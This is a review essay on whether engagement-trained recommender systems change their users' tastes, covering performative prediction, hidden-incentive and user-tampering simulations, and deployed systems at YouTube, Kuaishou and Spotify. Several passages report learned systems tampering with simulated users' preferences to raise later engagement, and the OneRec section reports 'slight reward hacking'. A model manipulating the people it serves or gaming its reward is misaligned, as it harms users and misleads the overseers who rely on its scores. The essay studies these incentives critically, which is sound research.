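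Hwang's argument weakens Zuboff's claims about power over users more than her claims about incentives. Companies will collect data for as long as advertisers believe it helps, whether or not it does. But if many advertisements have no effect, the companies selling them can't have the control over behaviour that she describes.

Estimates of how much the data adds to revenue vary widely. In 2019 Google switched off third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies recognise a browser on different websites, for a random group of users. Large publishers earned 52 per cent less on average from showing advertisements to these users. The same year, in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti examined millions of advertising sales at an American media company and found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4 per cent.

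Google sells advertising that relies on such tracking, so it had an interest in a high number. Its test probably also overstates what a general ban would cost, because advertisers could move their money to users who still had cookies. The lower estimate comes from ordinary sales records rather than an experiment, so users with and without cookies may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

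More relevant evidence for social media comes from experiments that Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran with Meta's advertisers for *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. They estimated that the typical cost of gaining one additional customer would rise by roughly a third without data from other websites and apps. They counted only customers whom the advertisements had brought in, which avoids eBay's problem. Targeting on Meta therefore does more than find people who were going to buy anyway, but that doesn't mean it changes what they want, since an advertisement may simply tell someone already looking for a piano teacher about one they hadn't heard of.

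In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly 8 per cent of its previous year's revenue. A loss that size is a strong reason to want the data, but it would leave Meta with most of its business. Meta also still had its records of what people did on Facebook and Instagram, so neither figure measures what it would earn from advertisements chosen without any personal data.

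## Why might a system trained on engagement learn to change its users?

A recommender that maximises clicks can find items that suit a user's tastes, or it can change those tastes so that they are easier to serve. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already do the second. He writes that they learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", since a system can feed a predictable user items that she is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

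### Does a more predictable user click more?

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a click with probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in units called nats. This is also the lowest average training loss any model could achieve on such clicks.

| Chance of a click | Entropy (nats) | Expected clicks per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 500 |
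| 99% | 0.056 | 990 |

An engagement goal favours users who click often, even if they are hard to predict. A user who clicks 1 per cent of the time is very easy to predict but generates little engagement. One who clicks half the time generates fifty times as much, although she is as hard to predict as anyone can be.

Russell's argument works better if "predictable" means that the system knows which items a user will click on. Suppose a feed can show either a left-wing or a right-wing article. Ann clicks on half the articles of each kind, while Beth clicks on 90 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. If the feed chose articles at random, they would click equally often. But if it shows Beth only left-wing articles, she clicks 90 per cent of the time. Beth is also more predictable, with an average entropy of 0.325 against Ann's 0.693.

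Even here, the extra clicks come from Beth's strong liking for one kind of article. If she also clicked on half of the right-wing articles, she would be harder to predict (0.509) but worth as much to the feed. Similarly, in the advertising auction Zuboff describes, the platform gained from more clicks whether or not people became easier to predict.

### A gain that takes two steps

A recommender can also get more clicks by changing someone's tastes without making him more predictable. Suppose a feed can show a man either a news story, which he clicks on with probability 0.30, or a video about restoring old radios, which he clicks on with probability 0.20. Showing him one radio video has a 0.5 chance of interesting him in the subject. If it does, he clicks on later radio videos with probability 0.60.

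A myopic system shows the news, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. Over two recommendations, the expected clicks are:

news both times: 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60

radio video first: 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.65

In the second line, the system shows another radio video if the taste has formed and goes back to news if it hasn't. The system has an incentive to change the man's taste only because it counts clicks on later recommendations. Over ten recommendations, starting with one radio video is worth 4.25 clicks, compared with 3.00 for news alone. If the system values a later click at less than two-thirds of an immediate one, news alone is again the better choice, even over two steps.

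If the man acquires the taste, the entropy of his clicks rises from 0.611 to 0.673, so he becomes slightly harder to predict. The incentive to change him therefore doesn't depend on Russell's claim about predictability.

This depends on what the system can observe. If it couldn't detect whether the taste had formed, its best option after the first radio video would be to show another. That gives 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.60, no better than news.

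If the man's initial chance of clicking on the radio video were 0.35, even a system that optimises only for the next click would show it, and any lasting interest he developed would be a side effect.

### Performative prediction

Most machine-learning theory assumes that a model has no influence on the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

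The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts goes back at least to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tell this history in a survey and apply the idea to feeds. If a model predicts that someone will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself less accurate, because drivers crowd onto a road they expect to be empty.

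Perdomo and colleagues measure a model's average loss on the data that result from using it. They call this the performative risk. If θ is the new model, φ is the model in use now, and D(θ) and D(φ) are the data that each would produce, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk into two parts:

performative risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part falls when the new model fits today's users better, which they call learning. The part in brackets falls when using the new model changes people in ways that make them easier for it to predict, which they call steering.

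A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how steering can lower the loss. The same idea can be applied to a feed, using invented numbers. Suppose that if the model predicted a 50 per cent click rate for everyone, fans of a hobby would click on a video about it 70 per cent of the time and other users 30 per cent. The platform gives the video a better or worse position depending on the prediction, which moves the real click rate by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50 per cent. The table shows the figures for fans, and those for other users mirror them.

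| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fitted to the original behaviour | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Model after repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Model with the lowest performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The last model exaggerates by more than six percentage points and still has the lowest error. Its predictions push fans to click more and other users to click less, which makes both groups easier to predict. Russell's mechanism works for a system that aims at accurate prediction if its training takes into account how predictions change users' behaviour.

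Ordinary retraining doesn't take into account how a model changes the population. Engineers collect data produced by the current model and look for the model that fits those data best, without comparing the populations that different models would create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining settles on a stable model, like the one in the middle row, if the loss function meets certain conditions and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) calls the stable model in one of its examples "oblivious to the performative effects". In another of the paper's examples, retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

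Accurate predictions don't prove that a company's feed leaves people's behaviour alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find models that shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes. The theory of performative prediction also doesn't treat steering people as a fault. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms that produce models that perform well on the data that results from deploying them, and a model could do so by steering people's behaviour.

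### When does training find the incentive?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods lead a system to exploit its own influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. In a feed, users may acquire new interests, or some may leave. A site that publishes inflammatory stories could drive moderate readers away, which would make the remaining readers easier to predict even if the stories changed nobody's mind.

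"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the training method wouldn't lead the system to that behaviour even with unlimited practice, and revealed if it would. Myopic training is one way to hide an incentive, since it doesn't reward the system for later benefits.

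In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. The training rewarded only the immediate result, so a program that optimised only for the current round should have defected. With a basic training method, it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward was still myopic, but selection favoured copies that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A company would be selecting in a similar way if it kept whichever version of its ranking had the most active users after six months.

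A system can also fail to be myopic without such selection. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it ignored future rewards. Programs that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards and the algorithm overestimated its value.

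Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender. In their simulation, a user's interest in a topic always rises after she sees an article about it at the top of the page, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up changes in both the users' interests and the mix of users. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues stress that users change in this environment "by construction", so the result concerns only how the training method affects the amount of change.

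As a remedy, the researchers moved each program between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

Engineers can look for such incentives before training a system. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For a feed, one arrow leads from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another leads from her opinions to her clicks, which are the system's goal. Because her opinions lie on a path from the decision to the goal, the system may have what they call an instrumental control incentive over them. It has this incentive if its score would change were it able to choose its influence on her opinions separately from everything else it does.

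Everitt and colleagues propose removing the second arrow by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. The system would then gain nothing by changing those tastes. The separate model's predictions must not reflect the influence of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

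*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this proposal to question how reliable such diagrams are, because the result of the analysis can depend on how the system calculates predicted clicks. Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that an incentive to control something else could lead to the same decisions. In the radio example with an initial click probability of 0.35, a system could create the taste just by pursuing immediate clicks.

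The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An arrow looks the same whether a post changes one reader in two or one in a million.

### User tampering in a simulated feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies these diagrams to systems trained by reinforcement learning. It defines user tampering as influencing a user's opinions as part of a strategy to increase later engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect the user's interests and doing so would increase its expected reward. The system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

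This comparison avoids the question of what software intends. It also shows why a feed full of extreme posts isn't enough evidence that a system has learned to change its users. If those posts get clicks immediately, the system would show them even if nobody's views ever changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, who range from "strong left" to "strong right", and three sources of articles. The strong-left user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for the other two kinds. Each session has 30 recommendations. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

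The recommender learned through a basic form of Q-learning, chosen because it provably moves towards the best strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although they got few clicks. It then showed left-wing articles to the now more partisan user for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who weren't included in training. The centrist user's tastes didn't respond to recommendations, so the recommender showed articles that matched them.

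A much simpler strategy did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a safer strategy performed nearly as well. But it also suggests that deliberate tampering gained the system little, even in a simulation designed to make tampering possible. The comparison isn't perfect, since the random phase includes some articles from the opposing side, which also polarise the user.

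The simulated users also can't leave. A real person who gets a long run of articles she dislikes might close the app before the strategy works. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on this work. It lets users leave and trains some recommenders with explicit rewards for polarising or depolarising them. Sparr states that the thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering happens now, or even that current methods make it possible.

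### Learned user models and "safe shifts"

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tried to predict how a recommender would change people before its release. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it could infer each user's tastes and simulate how they would develop under a different recommender. The model learned from the data how tastes change, so the researchers only had to assume how a person's current tastes determine her choices.

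Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. At each step, users moved towards tastes they expected to be more rewarding given what the feed was showing. Users whose tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers therefore assumed the link between predictability and engagement in Russell's argument.

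| Value of the items users chose | Myopic system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the tastes they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

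The penalty in the last column is based on what Carroll and colleagues call safe shifts. They more or less trust two outcomes, keeping one's original tastes and changing as one would with a random feed, and they penalise a system for departing from them. They don't try to define a harmful change. The penalised system got 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one and 8 per cent less than the myopic one. When the researchers used their learned model instead of the simulated users' true behaviour, the scores changed considerably, but the penalised system still came out ahead.

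### What the simulations assume about users

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not all be like this. The same limit applies to the other simulations. If recommendations can change a simulated user's taste, and changing it increases the system's reward, a good enough training method should learn to do so.

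More recent work shows that users can change even without any such incentive. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a contextual bandit that treats users' tastes as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the bandit still learns what the population likes. But the more it relies on items that have already done well, instead of exploring, the more it can polarise users.

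| Study | How recommendations change simulated users |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest in the top article's topic always rises; users who dislike the article return less often |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Articles from the opposing side strengthen a partisan's liking for her own side |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users move towards tastes that promise more engagement with what the feed shows |
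| Lankireddy and colleagues | Tastes move towards the recommended items |

These assumptions conflict. If a feed shows left-wing articles to a conservative, he becomes more interested in left-wing articles under the first rule and in right-wing articles under the second. To move him further right, a system would need opposite strategies in the two simulations. Only research on people can show which rule is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between topics such as politics and old radios.

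### Could a real system find the gain?

A system may have an incentive to change its users but lack the ability. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that today's systems do. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be lost in noise and outweighed by the larger gain from showing people what they already like.

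The radio example assumes a 50 per cent chance that one video creates a taste, which is implausibly high. With two recommendations, the strategy is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in three, but with a hundred, the threshold falls to about one in 300. A long horizon can therefore make even a weak influence worthwhile.

But a weak influence is also hard to detect. If the chance is one in 200, starting with a radio video adds about 0.05 clicks over a hundred recommendations to the 30 that news would get anyway. An experiment would need about 150,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. A large platform has enough users, but it would have to find the effect among millions of videos whose influence may vary from person to person. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a system would learn subtle strategies for particular users. A system could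 more easily discover a broad pattern, such as one kind of video bringing many people back.

The forum post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling him about something. If YouTube introduces a man to a channel and he watches ten more of its videos, he may have wanted such videos all along. The probabilities in the radio example and the system's reward would be the same whether the recommendation changed his tastes or only told him about the channel.

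### Which changes are manipulation?

Even a proven change in someone's tastes isn't necessarily harmful. People take up hobbies, change their minds after a good argument and get bored with bands. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, but writers disagree about which changes belong in which category.

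Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that an outside party manipulates someone when it deliberately changes her preferences without her permission. Some philosophers add that the manipulation must be hidden from her, but Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Franklin and colleagues cite, asks instead whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice.

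"Deliberate" is an awkward word for a learning algorithm. We could instead use Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison and check whether the system would have made the same recommendation if the user's preferences couldn't change. But that test would also flag a music service that plays accessible jazz first so that a listener comes to enjoy more difficult records later. Many people would call that good teaching, so the test can identify a strategy of changing preferences but can't show whether the strategy is wrong.

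### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin answer that a recommender needs to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish he didn't, and one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. The man in the radio example may welcome his new interest if he has been looking for a hobby, or resent it if he has been trying to spend fewer evenings on his phone, though he clicks just as often in either case.

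Kasirzadeh and Evans criticise the earlier remedies for ignoring this difference. A penalty for departing from the tastes people would develop with a random feed also discourages changes they would welcome. Basing the reward on someone's original tastes has a similar problem. In their example, a user who becomes interested in politics on her own would keep getting hardly any political articles, because the system would rely on an outdated picture of her tastes.

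People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues contrast changes that come from learning or self-chosen plans with induced addiction, which they don't consider acceptable. A woman might be happy for a feed to interest her in history by showing her good documentaries, but not by sending her notifications until she opens them out of habit.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes. It could also ask for consent before showing something that is likely to change them, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could change someone's meta-preferences before asking for her consent. Franklin and colleagues also argue that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference,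 so a faint wish to enjoy opera wouldn't justify filling a feed with it.

Asking for consent would also require the recommender to predict how each item will change each user, much as Carroll and colleagues try to do with their model. A company that could predict this well enough to warn users could also use the predictions to choose items that change users in the most profitable ways.

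## Do recommenders in use plan far enough ahead to shape their users?

Changing people's tastes can raise a recommender's score if that score includes their later behaviour. Companies' own papers describe a few systems that count later behaviour, over periods from a few hours to two months. These systems are exceptions. In the Spotify paper *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write that recommendation algorithms are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics".

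### YouTube: hours, then days

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method. The training credits a video for what the viewer does over the next four to ten hours, so it counts a long evening on YouTube but not a return visit the following week.

The system was one of many that retrieved candidate videos for a separate model to rank. It learned from records in which other recommenders had chosen most of the videos. It could learn that a video about old radios tends to come before a long evening of viewing, but the records were a poor guide to what would happen if it showed that video and then followed it with a sequence of videos it had planned.

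The largest gain in the paper, 0.85 per cent more viewing time, came from correcting for YouTube's practice of recommending a whole page of videos at once. Both systems in that test used the same reward, so the result doesn't show how much looking ahead helps.

SlateQ, a method tested on YouTube, plans far enough ahead to shape its users. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), engineers replaced predicted immediate engagement in YouTube's ranking score with predicted engagement over several visits. They left the score's other terms and the model's inputs unchanged. Later visits counted for less, and visits after a set number of days, which the paper doesn't specify, didn't count at all. Users in the test had longer sessions than users with the ranker that used immediate engagement. This doesn't prove that their tastes changed, because SlateQ could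 have got the same result by recommending the first episode of a good series. The paper doesn't report a full launch.

### Kuaishou: the time until people return

The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has trained part of its ranking directly on retention. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring formula like X's. A reinforcement-learning system chooses the formula's eight weights for each request, so they are not fixed by hand. The system is trained to shorten the time between visits, and is also rewarded immediately for viewing time and interactions.

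Each later gap between visits counts 95 per cent as much as the one before it, so a gap twenty visits away still counts more than a third as much as the first. Someone who opens the app twice a day would reach that gap in ten days.

This is a clear case of a company rewarding software for a lasting change in what people do. But the system sets weights and doesn't pick videos. It could learn that a certain user comes back sooner when predicted comments count for more, though it has no direct way to interest him in a subject such as old radios. Planning beyond the next visit also brought only a small benefit in a simulator built from Kuaishou's data. Users returned after 2.00 days on average with a basic version that considered only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days with one that considered many gaps.

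### Spotify: two months with a podcast

Spotify's system looks further ahead. For podcasts that a listener hasn't tried, Maystre and colleagues use this score:

score = P(first listen) × (1 + expected days of further listening over the next 60 days)

Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance of trying a celebrity interview show and, if she tries it, would return on two days. She has a 6 per cent chance of trying a history show, but would return to that on nine days. A myopic system recommends the interview show because she is more likely to try it. Spotify's formula ranks the history show higher, scoring it 0.60 against 0.30 for the interview show.

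In one test, Spotify gave each user a single recommendation and tracked listening for 60 days. Among users for whom the methods under test hadn't all picked the same show, the long-horizon method led to fewer first listens than the myopic one, but 81 per cent more minutes with the recommended show. A larger test changed one row of the home screen for nine weeks, and by the eighth week total podcast listening was up 1.7 per cent.

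Maystre and colleagues say they want to help people form listening habits. This may not require changing anyone's tastes, because the model learns which shows people with similar tastes have stuck with and can succeed by finding a show the listener would have liked anyway. It also assumes that recommending one show has no effect on listening to others. If a true-crime podcast turns a listener into a fan of the genre who tries five more, the system doesn't count that extra listening as a benefit of recommending the first.

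### Generative recommenders

Since 2025 several companies have replaced part of the usual process with generative recommenders, which produce the code that identifies a video piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. Engineers train them on users' past behaviour, then often tune them with rewards. This tuning often uses reinforcement learning, but the reward is usually for a single item.

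Kuaishou presented its version in *OneRec* (2025) and explained the tuning in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The model proposes 512 videos for a user, and a second network scores each one from predicted reactions such as watching for a long time, liking and commenting. The tuning then makes the model more likely to propose the videos that scored above average. The score doesn't depend on what the user does after the video. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that systems of this kind learn to match the ranker that scores their proposals and don't optimise long-term reward.

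In one comparison, a change to OneRec's training raised predicted viewing by 5.6 per cent but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. Kuaishou's engineers attribute the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model learned to raise its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. They trace this to a poorly defined reward, which in this test was predicted viewing alone.

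*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on what users did, mainly how long they played the video. This reward increased time in the app more than one based on a predicted score, which did more to increase interactions such as likes. Other systems also reward immediate responses. *HGenPush* (2026), on push notifications, uses fixed rules to score each video by how people consumed it. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that creates videos for individual users, with clicks and conversions as the core reward.

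Netflix comes closer to planning ahead. In *GenRec* (2026), its engineers estimate how strongly short-term events correlate with long-term outcomes, and give the more strongly correlated events more weight in the training loss. They preferred this to full reinforcement learning because it is simpler and cheaper to run. But the method relies on correlation. If people who finish documentaries tend to stay subscribed, the model will favour documentaries, even if they aren't the reason people stay.

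The online shop JD has a different system with the same name. *GenRec* (2026) reports that it raised clicks by 8.5 per cent before reward tuning and 9.5 per cent after. JD has fully deployed the tuned version. On Kwai, an app in Brazil, generative retrieval already supplies 57 per cent of the videos people see, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026).

| System | Length of live test | Main gain | Use |
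|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE | Several days | Viewing time +0.85% | Became the production model |
| YouTube, SlateQ | Three weeks | Longer sessions | Small share of users |
| Kuaishou, retention training | Over 100 days | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% | Fully launched |
| Spotify, podcasts | Nine weeks | Podcast minutes +1.7% | In production in several parts of the app |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | One week | Time in app +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Lite) | About 25% of requests |
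| Kwai, several decoders | One week | Time in app +0.37% | Tested on 7% of devices |

### A/B testing as a slow optimiser

A myopic model can still change people, because engineers keep the versions that raise daily use in A/B tests, including any that raise it by forming habits nobody planned. Later changes build on the versions they keep. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeatedly copied the most successful of their myopic programs.

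How strong this selection is depends on what a test can detect. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01 per cent in its seven-day retention measure as statistically significant. If that is the usual 95 per cent threshold, and the company keeps every change that passes, the chances are as follows:

| True effect on retention | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −0.002% | 0.9% |
| None | 2.5% |
| +0.002% | 5.8% |
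| +0.01% | 50% |
| +0.02% | 97.5% |

Changes with large effects nearly always pass testing, but the effects of small ones are mostly too small to distinguish from noise. If a thousand changes each raised retention by 0.002 per cent through habit, and another thousand lowered it by the same amount, about 58 of the helpful ones and 9 of the harmful ones would pass, for a total gain of about 0.1 per cent. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a single project, a new ranking model with related adjustments, produced a larger gain of 0.162 per cent, equivalent to about a million more daily users.

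Selection also works only if some changes succeed, and few do. *ConAlign* (2026), another Kuaishou paper, calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve" and says that most changes to the algorithm have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement.

Short tests favour effects that appear quickly. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a week-long test that was one of Kuaishou's most significant retrieval experiments of that year. A habit of checking the app might show up within a week, but a gradual change in someone's taste in music or politics probably wouldn't. At Spotify the benefits took many weeks to appear in full, and Maystre and colleagues warn that early measurements could severely underestimate them. The slow route is therefore more likely to produce habits of using an app than changes in what people like.

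Staff can also work against what the metrics favour. OneRec began showing more videos from viral content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. Kuaishou's engineers reduced the reward for these videos once they exceeded a set share of the feed, which cut their exposure by 9.59 per cent. Viewing time held steady, though, so this doesn't show what the company would do if such a correction drove users away.

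You can't tell from a retention figure whether people returned because the feed suited them better or because it had changed them. A company could find out by giving two groups different feeds for six months, then showing both the same feed, ranked without their recent history. If the earlier feeds had changed people's tastes, the groups would keep choosing differently. If the company tested many feed changes this way and the difference vanished at once each time, that would be strong evidence against the slow route.

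### Did it become harder to leave a genre on Amazon?

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can look for traces of shaping in public data. Rystrøm tested Zuboff's claim that companies make people more predictable by making it harder for them to change their preferences. The test used about 51 million book ratings that some 15 million people left on Amazon between 1998 and 2018.

The measure, called barrier-to-exit, is meant to capture how much effort it takes a reader to show that her preferences have changed. For each reader and category, such as thrillers, Rystrøm multiplied each rating by how well the book fitted the category and added up the results for each period. A reader's preference counts as changed when this total goes from more than two standard deviations above her recent average to more than two below it. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between, so it is 10 if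 those totals are 4, 3 and 3, and 4 if there is a single total of 4.

After adjusting for how much people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over twenty years. The trend was statistically very clear, but Rystrøm says it isn't a "smoking gun".

Only about 50,600 people had rated enough books and changed their preferences in the way the study required. This excludes anyone whom recommendations had kept in one genre permanently, which would be the most extreme case of what the study was looking for. It also excludes people who switched without any ratings in between. The study had few observations from Amazon's early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

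More seriously, the data don't include the recommendations. Amazon's system probably relies mostly on what people browse and buy, and shoppers also use ratings to advise each other. There is also no comparison group of people who shopped without recommendations. The barrier could have risen because Amazon sold more thrillers each year, giving readers more to rate before they tired of the genre. Even if recommendations caused the trend, that wouldn't show that the software gained from it or planned it.

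Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. The range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations. On that site at least, users' own choices seem to have narrowed the range more than the recommendations did.

The nearest equivalent on a social feed is the TikTok study by Kaplan and colleagues, in which unwanted topics often came back once test accounts stopped marking videos "Not Interested". That resembles a barrier to exit, but test accounts have no tastes of their own, so the study measured how hard it is to change a feed and didn't measure how hard the feed makes it for people to change their tastes.

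### How much of the incentive is present?

Some deployed recommenders have an incentive to shape their users, but it is limited. Kuaishou's retention system scores better if it gets people into a lasting habit of opening the app, and Spotify's podcast recommender scores better if it gets them into a lasting habit of following a show. Neither system is directly rewarded for making people more predictable or for moving them towards a particular kind of content, although either could happen as a side effect.

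To shape its users as the simulations suggest, a recommender would need both wide control over what people see and a reward that covers a long period. Each system described here has only one of these. Kuaishou's retention system has a reward that covers many visits, but it only adjusts eight weights. Spotify's has a reward that covers two months, but it scores each show separately. OneRec can choose among a vast number of videos, but its reward covers only the current one.

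Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK developed a method that combines more of these elements, but over a shorter period. It selects music tracks one at a time to maximise likes and listening over a whole session. It can also simulate how the listener would respond to later tracks before choosing the next one. So far they have tested it only on recorded data.

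## Does what people engage with match what they want?

A recommender that doesn't change its users' tastes can still serve them badly. Nearly all of these systems learn from behaviour, and people often do things they would rather not do. A woman may click on a story about a celebrity's paternity scandal and regret it a minute later, but her click looks the same in the data as a click on an article she was hoping to find. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that this is basically why optimising for engagement fails. The platform's operators don't know what someone's experience was after the click.

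Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Either can differ from what is good for a person, but if the two differ a lot from each other, a feed based on one will serve the other poorly.

### Chips, salad and two selves

Suppose a party guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping he moves it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn this example into a mathematical model of a feed. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can only observe how long they stay.

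Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. She sees one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
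- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self carry on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit begins with a phase in which the reflective self is interested. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self may keep her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her, so each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

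expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected net value is negative. The table shows the results of the formulas with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Continued interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
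| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

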